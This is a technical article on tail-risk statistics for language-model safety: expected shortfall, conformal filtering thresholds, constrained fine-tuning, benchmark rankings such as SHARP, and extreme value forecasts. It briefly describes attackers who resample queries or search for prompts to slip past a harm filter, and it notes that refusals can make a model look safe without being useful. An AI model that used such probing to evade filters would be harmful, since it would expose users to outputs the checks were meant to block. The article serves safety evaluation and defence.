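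For language models, researchers have mostly used tail measures in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce responses that score well with a reward model, itself trained on people's preferences. The usual goal is a high average reward. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula with rewards in place of losses, so that training can target the worst share of responses. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose which quantiles of the reward to improve. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the distribution of harm costs and compares this with limiting the expected cost.

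### The price of looking only at the tail

The expected shortfall for the worst 5% of 1,000 scores is the average of the 50 worst scores. The other 950 only help to locate the start of the tail. If losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the expected shortfall is about 4. Estimating it takes about 39 times as much data as estimating the mean with the same standard error, or about 2.4 times as much for the same percentage error. With heavier tails, expected shortfall needs even more data relative to the mean. Daouia and Stupfler note that critics consider expected shortfall too conservative and too sensitive to extreme observations, though statisticians disagree about how robust a risk measure needs to be.

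The judge's mistakes also affect expected shortfall more than the mean. Suppose 1,000 responses are all harmless, but the judge wrongly gives ten of them the maximum score of 1 and the rest 0. The mean is 0.01, while the expected shortfall over the worst 5% is 0.2. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem in training. When the target is the worst 5% of outcomes, one outcome can count up to 20 times as much as in a mean. Someone can exploit this by corrupting the preference data.

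Another drawback of expected shortfall is that forecasts of it are harder to check. Suppose two teams forecast the harm a model will do next month, and we want to know afterwards whose forecast was better. If they forecast the mean, we can compare squared errors, because the true mean has the lowest expected squared error. A different scoring rule works for quantiles. Statisticians call a measure elicitable if it has a scoring rule that the true value optimises, and expected shortfall does not have one.

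A small example shows why. Under distribution F, every response does 1 unit of harm. Under distribution G, 2.5% of responses do 2 units and the rest do none. The expected shortfall of the worst 5% is 1 in both cases. If some scoring rule made 1 the best forecast under F and under G, it would also make 1 the best forecast for an equal mixture of the two, because the expected score for the mixture is the average of the two expected scores. But in the mixture, 1.25% of responses do 2 units of harm and 50% do 1 unit, so the expected shortfall is

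$$\frac{0.0125 \times 2 + 0.0375 \times 1}{0.05} = 1.25 .$$

The remedy is to ask forecasters for the 95% quantile as well. It is 1 under F and 0 under G, so no single pair of numbers is right for both, and the counterexample no longer works. Daouia and Stupfler report that expected shortfall and the quantile are jointly elicitable, meaning that scoring rules exist for the pair and forecasts can still be checked. They also discuss expectiles, which can be both coherent and elicitable on their own but are harder to interpret.

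Testers can still measure expected shortfall on a sample of responses. This limitation matters if a company forecasts the tail before release and others want to hold it to the forecast. In that case, the company should publish the quantile alongside the expected shortfall.

### Conformal tail risk control, step by step

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to keep a language model's expected shortfall below a chosen limit without retraining the model. (A different team wrote *Expected Harm*.) People's ratings define the harm, but people can't rate every response in real use. A classifier can, but its scores may disagree with theirs. The method therefore calibrates a single number, the classifier score $\lambda$ at which the system starts rejecting responses.

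1. Draw $n$ prompts at random from the population of interest and sample many responses to each. Discard responses that are of low quality or too similar to one another.
2. Have people rate the harm of every remaining response, and have the classifier score the same responses.
3. For each possible threshold $\lambda$, keep the responses that the classifier scores below $\lambda$. For each prompt, record the worst human rating among them, or 0 if none is left.
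4. Calculate the expected shortfall of these $n$ ratings and add a margin for sampling error.
5. Choose the largest $\lambda$ for which the result stays within the limit, both at that threshold and at every lower one.

In step 4, the margin is $z\hat\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. For 95% confidence $z$ is 1.645, and

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)^2}\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big(\max(r_i, \hat q_\alpha)\big),$$

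where $r_i$ is the worst rating for prompt $i$ and $\hat q_\alpha$ is the sample quantile. The formula replaces every rating below the quantile by the quantile itself, so only variation in the tail counts, and then magnifies it. If the standard deviation of the resulting values is 0.1 and the target is the worst 10%, the margin is 0.02 with 6,000 prompts and 0.07 with 500.

In use, the system samples responses until the classifier scores one below $\lambda$. If each attempt on a given prompt succeeds with probability $p$, it takes $1/p$ attempts on average. A few difficult prompts can account for much of the sampling. If 99% of prompts always succeed on the first attempt and 1% succeed on only one attempt in a hundred, the average is about two attempts per prompt, and that 1% accounts for about half of all attempts. The system could also decline to answer, which counts as zero harm.

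#### What the method guarantees

As the number of calibration prompts grows, the probability that the true expected shortfall is within the limit approaches the chosen confidence level, such as 95%, or a higher value. This guarantee holds for any language model and even with a poor classifier, because the calibration measures the harm in the responses the system accepts. A poor classifier does make the system reject more responses. Because step 3 uses the worst accepted response to each prompt, the guarantee holds even if someone always picks the most harmful accepted response.

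The main assumption is that prompts in real use come from the same population as the calibration prompts. Chen, Shen and colleagues say the guarantee may not hold when the population changes, as it does when attackers look for prompts that get past the filter. The proof also assumes that the ratings are bounded and have a continuous distribution, and that the classifier was trained on separate data. Ratings with many exact zeros do not strictly meet the continuity condition.

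The paper's theorem for this margin applies only in the limit of large samples, although the paper describes its guarantees as finite-sample. Two older methods of calculating the margin, which bound all quantiles at once, give guarantees that hold at any sample size, but they are more cautious and so reject more responses.

#### The toxicity experiment

Chen, Shen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that can lead a model to write something toxic. They used Llama 2 7B, a small open-weight model from Meta, to generate 40 responses to each prompt, and kept at most 32. They used 60% of the prompts for calibration and 40% for testing, and tried to keep the expected shortfall of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of outcomes within limits ranging from 0.15 to 0.35.

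Deleting the worst outcomes and recalculating expected shortfall shows how strict those limits are. Expected shortfall was about 0.81 after deleting the worst 1%, 0.36 after 10% and 0.14 after 20%. Meeting the limits therefore requires roughly the same improvement as removing the most toxic 10–20% of outcomes.

On the test prompts, the method kept expected shortfall within the limit in every setting. The two more cautious margins did too, but they needed more attempts per response, and the gap widened as the target moved further into the tail. The number of attempts fell as the classifier's rank correlation with the "human" ratings rose, from 0.57 to 0.68 to 0.78 across the three versions trained.

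To save money, the team used Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, to simulate the human ratings, and retrained copies of it on biased data to serve as the flawed machine judge. With real people, calibrating on 6,000 prompts with up to 32 responses each could require as many as 192,000 rated responses. The experiment is good evidence that the statistics work for moderately bad outcomes that are common in the calibration data. But the worst 10% of toxic comments are far more common than a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations, and if the calibration prompts contain no such failure, they can't be used to measure how well the threshold blocks it.

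### A threshold that adapts to attackers

The same four researchers have since dropped the assumption that prompts come from a fixed population (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*). Their new method adjusts the threshold after every round instead of setting it once. An adversary may choose each round's prompt and responses after seeing the current threshold.

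In round $t$, the system uses threshold $\lambda_t$ and then learns the harm $R_t$ of what it let through. It calculates the expression from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula for that one round and moves the threshold accordingly:

$$\ell_t = c_t + \frac{\max(R_t - c_t,\, 0)}{1-\alpha}, \qquad \lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t - \gamma\,(\ell_t - m),$$

where $m$ is the limit and $\gamma$ is the step size. A second rule updates $c_t$, so that it follows the quantile of the harm so far. Take the settings from the experiment, with $\alpha$ at 85%, $m$ at 0.1 and $\gamma$ at 0.05, and suppose $c_t$ is 0.05. A round without harm raises the threshold by 0.0025. A round with a harm of 0.8 lowers it by about 0.25, so it takes about 99 harmless rounds to undo the effect of one bad response.

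After $T$ rounds, the expected shortfall of the harm that actually occurred is at most $m + C/\sqrt{T}$ for some constant $C$, whatever the adversary does. Comparable methods for controlling a mean have an excess that shrinks faster, on the order of $1/T$. The constant $C$ is also large enough that, with the settings above, the proof still allows an excess of about 0.1, as large as the limit itself, after roughly 10,000 rounds.

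The team tested the method on Llama 3.2-3B with the same kind of simulated ratings. The mix of responses stayed the same in one version of the test, became steadily more toxic in another, and also jumped unpredictably in the last. The adaptive threshold kept expected shortfall close to 0.1 in all three. For comparison, the team set a fixed threshold from the first 1,000 samples with the 2025 method. That threshold was so strict that expected shortfall stayed far below the limit, which means the system rejected more responses than it had to. The team measured toxicity and how the threshold moved, but not how helpful the surviving responses were.

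They also applied the method to a portfolio of US stocks and government bonds from 1991 to 2025, using the share of money in stocks as the threshold. With a fixed allocation, expected shortfall rose substantially during the 2008 financial crisis and after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The adaptive allocation kept it near the limit, with moderate fluctuations.

Unlike a portfolio's losses, the harm done by a chatbot's response often isn't known by the end of the day. The method needs a trustworthy harm rating after every round, so human raters, who were too expensive for everyday use in the 2025 method, would have to be available all the time. The guarantee also applies to the record as a whole. The threshold becomes stricter after a severe failure, which helps if many similar attempts follow but is too late if the first failure is irreversible.

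### Limiting how many safety examples get worse

Filtering leaves the model unchanged, whereas *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) controls the tail during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a new task. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if the new data are harmless. Developers often counter this by limiting the average deterioration on a set of safety examples. But an average limit of 0.05 would allow 4% of the examples to deteriorate by a full unit if the rest stayed the same.

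Entesari and Fazlyab limit an exceedance probability instead. For each safety example, they measure how much less likely the model has become to give the desired safe response:

$$\Delta_i = \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_i \mid x_i) - \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_i \mid x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt, $y_i$ the safe response and $\pi$ the probability that the model assigns to it. At most 5% of the examples may have $\Delta_i$ above 0.1. Optimisation theory calls this a chance constraint.

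Counting examples above a threshold gives a training algorithm no gradient to follow, because a small change in the model usually leaves the count the same. The training method therefore replaces the count with a sloping function that is never below it, $\max(1 + k(\Delta_i - 0.1),\, 0)$, and requires the function's average to be at most 0.05. With $k = 10$, the function is ten times any deterioration and zero for any improvement. The average deterioration, with improvements counted as zero, can then be at most 0.005.

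Setting $c = 0$ in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula shows that the expected shortfall of the worst 5% of deteriorations is at most 20 × 0.005 = 0.1. The constraint used in training is therefore stricter than the chance constraint, because it limits the average of the worst 5% to 0.1 as well as limiting the number of examples that deteriorate by more than 0.1.

At each training step, the algorithm calculates the usual update for the new task. If the update satisfies the constraint, the algorithm applies it unchanged. Otherwise, it corrects the update just enough to satisfy the constraint. This needs a second pass through the model and roughly doubles the time per step.

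#### Results and the cost in accuracy

In deliberately harsh tests, Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three open-weight models on safe responses, then fine-tuned them on 1,000 examples. Half of the examples paired harmful requests with harmful answers, and the other half taught one of three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, or solving school mathematics problems. They then used a classifier to assess the models' responses to 700 harmful prompts. The trade-off was clearest in the mathematics task.

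| Model | Harmful responses: before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint | Maths accuracy: before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 35.0% | 63.7% | 36.0% | 17.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 54.6% | 68.1% | 54.8% | 25.0% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% | 89.4% | 79.4% | 17.5% | 35.5% | 26.8% |

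The constraint kept the rate of harmful responses within about one percentage point of its starting level on all three models. The smaller Qwen model lost most of the potential accuracy gain from fine-tuning, reaching 26.7% instead of 63.3%. The larger Qwen model had no such loss. These accuracies are averages over three training runs with 200 test questions each, and they varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points for the smaller Qwen model.

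The constraint reduced performance only slightly on the two easier tasks. On film reviews, the smaller Qwen model reached 95.7% accuracy with the constraint and 97.3% without. Raising the share of harmful fine-tuning data from 5% to 50% also had much less effect with the constraint. The rate of harmful responses rose from 31.1% to 34.0%, compared with 42.5% to 54.6% under ordinary fine-tuning.

The constraint preserves the model's starting level of safety, which was sometimes poor. Meta's released version of Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful responses to 55.3% of the prompts. The rate rose to 78.6% after the initial training on safe responses, and fine-tuning with the constraint kept it near 79%.

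Controlling the tail on the safety examples did not always control the tail of the harm scores. Entesari and Fazlyab also report the 90% quantile of the classifier's harm probability for the two Qwen models. For the larger model, it rose from 0.78 before fine-tuning to between 0.82 and 0.86 after fine-tuning with the constraint, depending on the task. Two competing defences, SafeLoRA and AsFT, had lower values on all three tasks. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the constraint applies to the probability of pre-written safe responses, while the harm scores rate the responses the model writes itself. Entesari and Fazlyab suggest applying the constraint to the model's own responses in future work.

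It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from targeting the tail. The main comparison covers ordinary fine-tuning and seven other defences, but not the same algorithm with a limit on average deterioration. Correcting each update before it does damage might have worked nearly as well with that limit.

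## Do tail measures rank models differently from averages?

The invented models A and B had equal means but very different tails. Real language models might differ in the same way. *SHARP* reports in its abstract that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in tail exposure. Abhishek and colleagues published the mean and the expected shortfall of every model they tested, so anyone can check this claim.

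### How *SHARP* scores a response

The prompts cover 901 socially sensitive questions, and each of the eleven models answered each prompt once. Three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) judged every response without being told which model wrote it. They graded four kinds of harm: bias, unfair treatment of groups, ethical problems, and epistemic unreliability (unsound or misleading claims). Their combined grades give each response four scores $h_1, \dots, h_4$ between 0 and 1.

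A plain average of the four would let three clean scores dilute a terrible one. Abhishek and colleagues instead calculate what they call the cumulative log-risk:

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{4} \ln\big(1 - h_i + 10^{-6}\big).$$

A response that scores 0.2 on all four kinds of harm has a log-risk of 0.89. One that scores 0.9 on bias and 0 on the rest has a log-risk of 2.30, and raising the 0.9 to 0.99 doubles that to 4.61. The small constant limits each kind of harm's contribution to 13.8, because the logarithm would otherwise be infinite at a score of exactly 1.

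The log-risk scale spreads out the severe responses, which a score capped at 1 would bunch together. But the spacing is a convention, and it can affect the ranking. On log-risk, Gemini 2.5 Pro has a slightly lower expected shortfall than Qwen3 235B (3.868 against 3.895). When the same responses are scored between 0 and 1, Gemini's expected shortfall is slightly higher (0.971 against 0.967).

### Two nearly identical rankings

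The table lists the models from the lowest mean log-risk to the highest. The last column is the expected shortfall divided by the mean.

| Model | Mean | Expected shortfall, worst 5% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 10.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 | 6.6 |
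| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 6.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.209 | 5.286 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 | 4.4 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 3.9 |

Ranking by expected shortfall instead of the average swaps Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro and leaves the other nine models in place. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.99, where 1 means identical.

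The twofold claim does not hold for any pair in the table. Some models have more than twice the expected shortfall of others, but in every such pair the means differ by a factor of at least 2.8, so the two models do not have "similar average risk". Abhishek and colleagues also write that the models are much further apart in the tail than on average. That is true of the absolute differences, because the shortfalls are larger numbers, but the relative differences are greater for the means. The highest mean is about 14 times the lowest, while the highest expected shortfall is about five times the lowest.

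GPT-OSS-120B ranks seventh and DeepSeek Chat eighth by both the mean and expected shortfall, so their order doesn't change. The paper nevertheless uses them as a worked example of a "decision flip", in which the tail reverses a choice based on the mean.

Abhishek and colleagues recommend setting a limit on expected shortfall, so that a buyer rules out every model above it, whatever its mean. With these eleven models, a limit of 4 would admit the first five in the table, as would a limit of 0.6 on the mean. Every limit on expected shortfall can be matched by a limit on the mean that admits the same models, except limits between 3.50 and 3.78, where Gemini 1.5 Pro passes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fails.

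#### Is the one swap real?

The worst 5% of 901 prompts is only about 45 prompts. To see how much the results depend on which prompts were in the set, the team redrew the 901 prompts at random, with repeats, 10,000 times and recalculated everything. The 95% interval for expected shortfall runs from 3.30 to 4.25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 3.15 to 3.83 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Each interval contains the other model's estimate, and the same is true of the means, so another set of 901 prompts could easily reverse the models' order on either measure.

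A single response can add more to a model's average than the 0.28 gap between the two models. If all three judges give a response the maximum score for one kind of harm, its log-risk is at least 13.8, which adds about 0.31 to an average over 45 responses. However, the models also swap ranks when the harm is scored between 0 and 1, so the stretched scale alone does not explain the swap.

Other choices move the ranking at least as much as going from the mean to the tail. Averaging the worst 10% or the worst 2.5% instead of the worst 5% reverses one pair. Leaving out either the Claude or the Gemini judge reverses three. (Both of those judges are also among the eleven models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest in the table, was one of the judges of its own responses.)

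Expected shortfall distinguished 44 of the 55 pairs of models with 95% confidence. This was fewer than the 48 distinguished by a test that compared the models prompt by prompt over all 901 prompts, even after that test was corrected for the number of comparisons. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% interval extends about 7% either side of the mean and about 20% either side of the expected shortfall.

### Where each model's harm is concentrated

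The ratio in the last column of the table is more informative than the ranking. It would be 1 if every response were equally harmful and 20 if the worst 5% of responses contained all the harm. It falls from 10.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 3.9 for Llama 3.1 405B. Dividing it by 20 gives the worst 5% of responses' share of a model's total log-risk, which is 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% for Llama 3.1 405B.

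The safest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has the most concentrated harm. Its worst 45 responses account for about half of its total harm. For Llama 3.1 405B, the worst 45 account for only a fifth, because that model also does badly on many ordinary prompts. Outside the worst 5% of responses, Llama's average log-risk is about 24 times that of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The worst responses can also involve different harms from those with the highest average scores. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, epistemic unreliability (making unsound claims) has the highest mean of the four scores but contributes only 18% of the log-risk in the worst 5% of responses, the smallest share. Bias contributes the most, at 35%, so a developer trying to prevent the worst responses would start with bias even though its mean is lower. The scoring formula may explain some of this difference. It multiplies the bias score by up to 1.5 when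 the bias is explicit or affects overlapping groups, which pushes severe cases towards 1, where log-risk rises steeply.

Abhishek and colleagues point out that a model can also get a low score by refusing or answering evasively. A model may therefore look safe on both measures without being useful.

### Ranking by stochastic dominance

The idea of ranking language models by their worst outputs is older than *SHARP*. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2023) uses stochastic dominance, a method from finance that compares whole distributions instead of single numbers. Its scores measure quality, so the worst outputs are in the lower tail.

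Model X dominates model Y in the first order if X has the higher quantile at every level: its worst responses are better than Y's worst, its median response is better than Y's median, and so on. Second-order dominance is easier to achieve. It requires

$$\int_0^p q^X_u \, du \;\ge\; \int_0^p q^Y_u \, du \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1},$$

where $q_u$ is the quantile at level $u$. Dividing both sides by $p$ turns them into the average of the worst share $p$ of responses. X must therefore do at least as well as Y on the worst 1%, the worst 5%, the worst half, and finally on all responses together, which is the mean. Anyone who dislikes risk, however mildly or strongly, would then choose X.

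Real models rarely dominate each other, because one is better at some values of $p$ and worse at others. For each pair of models X and Y, Nitsure and colleagues measure the gap between the two sides at every $p$, square it, and calculate what share of the total comes from values of $p$ where X is worse. A share of 0 means that X dominates, and 1 means that Y does. They average each model's shares over all the other models and rank the models by the result, with a significance test for each pair.

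Despite its purpose, this test gives the extreme tail little weight. The gap at $p$ is $p$ times the difference between the two averages, and the test squares that gap. A given difference on the worst 5% of responses therefore counts 1/400 as much as the same difference in the mean.

#### Flan-T5, sixth or last

In their main experiment, Nitsure and colleagues compared twelve models on 5,000 instructions. They used eight automatic measures of how well each response matched the expected one, and combined them into one score per response. For comparison, they also ranked the models by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure of how often a model beats the others, regardless of margin.

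Flan-T5, an older model from Google, ranked sixth by mean win rate, eleventh by the first-order test and last by the second-order test. Nitsure and colleagues use this case to warn that win rates don't show how badly a model can fail. However, five of the six places it dropped came from counting the size of the differences, since the first-order test compares all quantiles without giving extra weight to bad outcomes. Only one came from the second-order test's emphasis on the low end.

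The other models show the same pattern. Switching from the win rate to the first-order test reverses the order of 11 of the 66 pairs, and switching from the first-order to the second-order test reverses four. The experiment is good evidence against ranking models by win rate, but much weaker evidence that a tail measure and a mean would rank them differently.

A second experiment measured toxicity, which is closer to harm. Five models completed each of about 20,000 text openings ten times, and software scored the completions. On the full set, the first-order and second-order tests ranked the five models identically. The ranking did change with the text being scored. With toxic openings, MPT 30B came first and Llama 2 70B fourth when the software scored only the completion. When it scored the opening and completion together, the two models swapped places.

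### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *SHARP*, the prompt accounts for about 26% of the variation in log-risk and the model for 14%. The remaining 60% includes chance and the effect of prompts that are hard only for some models. Each model answered each prompt once, so separating the two would require repeated sampling.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt only once puts 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category, safe or unsafe, and recommends at least three responses per prompt. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, compared three responses per prompt with 100, for four models and about 90 prompts. With 100 responses, every model had fewer prompts with no failures, which is almost bound to happen because more responses give a model more chances to fail.

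Broadwater also calculated failure rates over all 9,000 responses per model. The extra responses make these rates more precise, but they are still averages, not tail measures. The rates also depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Gemma 3N E4B produced harmful responses 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. The ratio rises to 11.4 if any failure to refuse also counts, and falls to 2.5 if gibberish counts as well. Gemma has the higher failure rate under all three definitions.

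In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models, without tricks to get around safety training. They first collected one greedy response to each request, meaning the model always chose the most likely next piece of text. Then they sampled 10,000 responses to each request with the usual randomness. A judge scored the responses from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and scores of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

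| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last four models are almost equally safe by the greedy test, each giving one to five harmful responses. But after 10,000 samples, Llama 3.1 8B has produced a harmful response to about four times as many requests as Olmo 3 7B. This is the clearest example in these studies of models that score similarly on the greedy test but differ widely under repeated sampling.

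#### Why Llama and Qwen change places

Angell and colleagues also report that Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B with fewer samples per request, but to more requests after 1,000 samples. The other three models rank the same in both columns of the table.

The per-query harm probability $p(q)$ explains how this can happen. After $k$ independent attempts, the expected share of queries with at least one harmful response is

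$$S_k = \mathrm{E}\big[1 - (1 - p(q))^k\big].$$

With $k = 1$ attempt, the measure is the mean of $p(q)$, the expected violation rate. With a large $k$, it is roughly the share of queries whose harm probability exceeds $1/k$, which is an exceedance probability. As $k$ increases, the measure moves gradually from the average to the tail.

Suppose model C has a 1 in 100 probability of harm on a tenth of all queries and none on the rest. Model D has a 1 in 2,000 probability of harm on half of all queries.

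| Attempts per query | Model C: queries with a harmful response | Model D: queries with a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.025% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 10.0% | 19.7% |
| 10,000 | 10.0% | 49.7% |

If users send each query once, D does a quarter as much harm as C. But someone who can send each query 10,000 times can get a harmful response from D on five times as many queries as from C. Qwen probably resembles C, with more of its risk on queries that draw harmful responses fairly often, and Llama probably resembles D, with a small risk spread over more queries.

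The right ranking depends on the purpose. A company that wants to know how many harmful responses its users will receive needs the mean of $p(q)$ multiplied by the number of queries. A company worried about patient attackers needs $S_k$ with $k$ set to the number of attempts an attacker can make. Both are pass-or-fail measures, so they ignore severity.

Counting requests with at least one harmful response also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless responses to a request. But even if every harmful label Olmo 3 7B received were a mistake, the judge's error rate would be only about 1 in 50,000. The same error rate would account for 18% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, far short of 74%. The judge might make more mistakes on one model's style of writing than on another's, however, which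 could explain some of the gap of about ten percentage points between Llama and Qwen.

The table also compares two ways of generating text, so part of the increase may come from the switch to random sampling. Drawing 10,000 samples for each of 313 requests requires over three million responses per model, so Angell and colleagues later developed a way of estimating $p(q)$ that takes less compute.

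### When the tail can overturn the mean

Expected shortfall is the mean multiplied by the concentration ratio from the *SHARP* table. For two models X and Y,

$$\frac{\mathrm{ES}_X}{\mathrm{ES}_Y} = \frac{\mu_X}{\mu_Y} \times \frac{c_X}{c_Y},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean and $c$ is the ratio of expected shortfall to mean. The model with the lower mean has the higher expected shortfall only if its harm is more concentrated by a larger factor than the one separating the means. For the worst 5%, $c$ lies between 1 and 20, so a model whose mean is less than a twentieth of another's always has the lower expected shortfall too.

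In *SHARP*, the models' mean harm scores differ by a factor of up to 14 and their concentrations by a factor of up to 2.7, so most differences in the means are too large for the tail to reverse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro could swap ranks because their means are 3% apart and their concentrations 11% apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 235B came close to swapping, with means 5% apart and concentrations 4% apart.

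With pass-or-fail scores, a tail measure can tie two models that both fail more than 5% of the time, but it can never reverse the order that averages give. A graded score with a low ceiling also leaves little room for reversals. In the earlier example of models A and B, the severe failures were a thousand times as bad as the minor ones. None of these studies measures harm on such a scale, so their results can't rule out that tail measures would reorder models if testers could measure real damage.

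Reversals may also become more likely as models improve. The models in these studies all date from 2025 or earlier, and in *SHARP* the safer ones had more concentrated harm. If that pattern continues in newer models, developers will increasingly choose between models with low, similar average harm scores whose remaining harm comes from a few bad responses. Eleven models are too few to establish this trend, though.

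For now, expected shortfall is most useful as a tie-breaker. If the true gaps between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro match the measured gaps, and the two models' errors are independent, confirming the gap in expected shortfall with 95% confidence would take roughly 3,800 prompts. Confirming the gap in means would take about 36,000. A buyer who cares about severe responses could reasonably run the smaller test and choose the model by expected shortfall, since the difference in means is too small to matter much.

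## How can extreme value theory forecast failures that no test has shown?

Expected shortfall averages the worst results in a sample, so it can't include a failure that the sample doesn't contain. Engineers had this problem long before AI companies did. To design a breakwater, they may need to know the height of a wave that comes once in 50 years when they have only 20 years of measurements.

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that estimates how likely events are to be more extreme than any yet observed. It works because very different distributions have far tails of nearly the same shape. An engineer can estimate that shape from the highest observations and extend it beyond them. Jones and colleagues used this approach to forecast harmful language model responses that had not appeared in testing.

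### Two limit theorems

One theorem is about the largest of many observations. Let $M_n$ be the maximum of $n$ independent draws from the same distribution. The maximum tends to rise as $n$ grows, so statisticians subtract a suitable constant $b_n$ and divide by another, $a_n$. If $(M_n - b_n)/a_n$ then settles down to a limiting distribution that is not just a single fixed value, that distribution has the form

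$$G_\xi(x) = \exp\!\big[-(1 + \xi x)^{-1/\xi}\big], \qquad 1 + \xi x > 0 ,$$

apart from a change of location and scale. *EAGLE* (2026), a paper on detecting defects in industrial products, gives the theorem in this form and credits it to Fisher and Tippett, with a later formal treatment by Gnedenko. The number $\xi$ is the tail index, and its sign separates three families.

| Tail index | Family | What the tail does | Example |
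|---|---|---|---|
| $\xi < 0$ | Weibull | Stops at a finite maximum | Uniform distribution |
| $\xi = 0$ | Gumbel | Thins out quickly, roughly like an exponential | Bell curve |
| $\xi > 0$ | Fréchet | Thins out slowly, like a power of the loss | Pareto with exponent $1/\xi$ |

The exponential distribution shows how such a limit comes about. If $P(X > x) = e^{-x}$, subtracting $\log n$ from the maximum is enough to keep it steady, and

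$$P(M_n - \log n \le x) = \left(1 - \frac{e^{-x}}{n}\right)^{n} \longrightarrow \exp(-e^{-x}),$$

which is the Gumbel distribution, the form that $G_\xi$ takes as $\xi$ approaches zero.

The other theorem uses every observation above a high threshold $u$. Under essentially the same conditions, the amount by which an observation exceeds $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution:

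$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi},$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ is the same tail index as before. At $\xi = 0$ the right-hand side is $e^{-y/\sigma}$. Multiplying by $P(X > u)$, which testers can count, gives an exceedance probability for levels that no observation has reached.

The forecast depends heavily on $\xi$. Suppose 1% of losses exceed $u$, $\sigma$ is 1, and an insurer wants the level that only one loss in a million exceeds. That level is 9.2 units above $u$ if $\xi$ is 0, 36 units above if $\xi$ is 0.25, and 3.6 units above if $\xi$ is −0.25. When $\xi$ is −0.25, no loss can be more than 4 units above $u$.

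Both theorems assume independent draws from a single distribution. Test prompts often break this assumption, for example when many of them are rewordings of one another. The limit must also exist, as it does for most textbook continuous distributions but not for every distribution. Because both theorems are about limits, neither gives the sample size or the threshold at which the approximation becomes good, so a fitted tail still needs checking.

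### Giving a safety test a tail

Extreme value theory cannot extrapolate from pass-or-fail grades. Each response scores 0 if it passes and 1 if it fails, so the highest score in a test stays at 0 until a response fails. If all 1,000 responses pass, the results look the same whether the model was close to failing or far from it.

Jones and colleagues therefore work with the per-query harm probability $p$, which they call the elicitation probability. Two queries can both draw a refusal even though one has a 1 in 100 chance of a harmful response and the other a 1 in a billion chance. When the harmful response is one particular sentence, testers can calculate $p$ without sampling. The model computes a probability for each successive piece of text, and multiplying these gives the probability of the whole sentence, however small.

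Because $p$ cannot go above 1, Jones and colleagues stretch it onto a scale without limits by taking logarithms twice:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p).$$

With natural logarithms, the score is −2.63 when $p$ is one in a million, −1.53 when $p$ is 1% and 0.37 when $p$ is 50%. The forecast takes five steps.

1. Draw $m$ queries at random from the population that the model will meet, and measure $p$ for each.
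2. Convert each $p$ to its score $\psi$.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and estimate the share of all queries that score above the $i$-th highest as $i/(m+1)$.
4. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of these shares by least squares: $\log P(\psi > t) = a\,t + b$, with $a$ negative.
5. For a deployment of $n$ queries, find the score at which the line reaches a share of $1/n$, and convert it back to a probability $p_n$.

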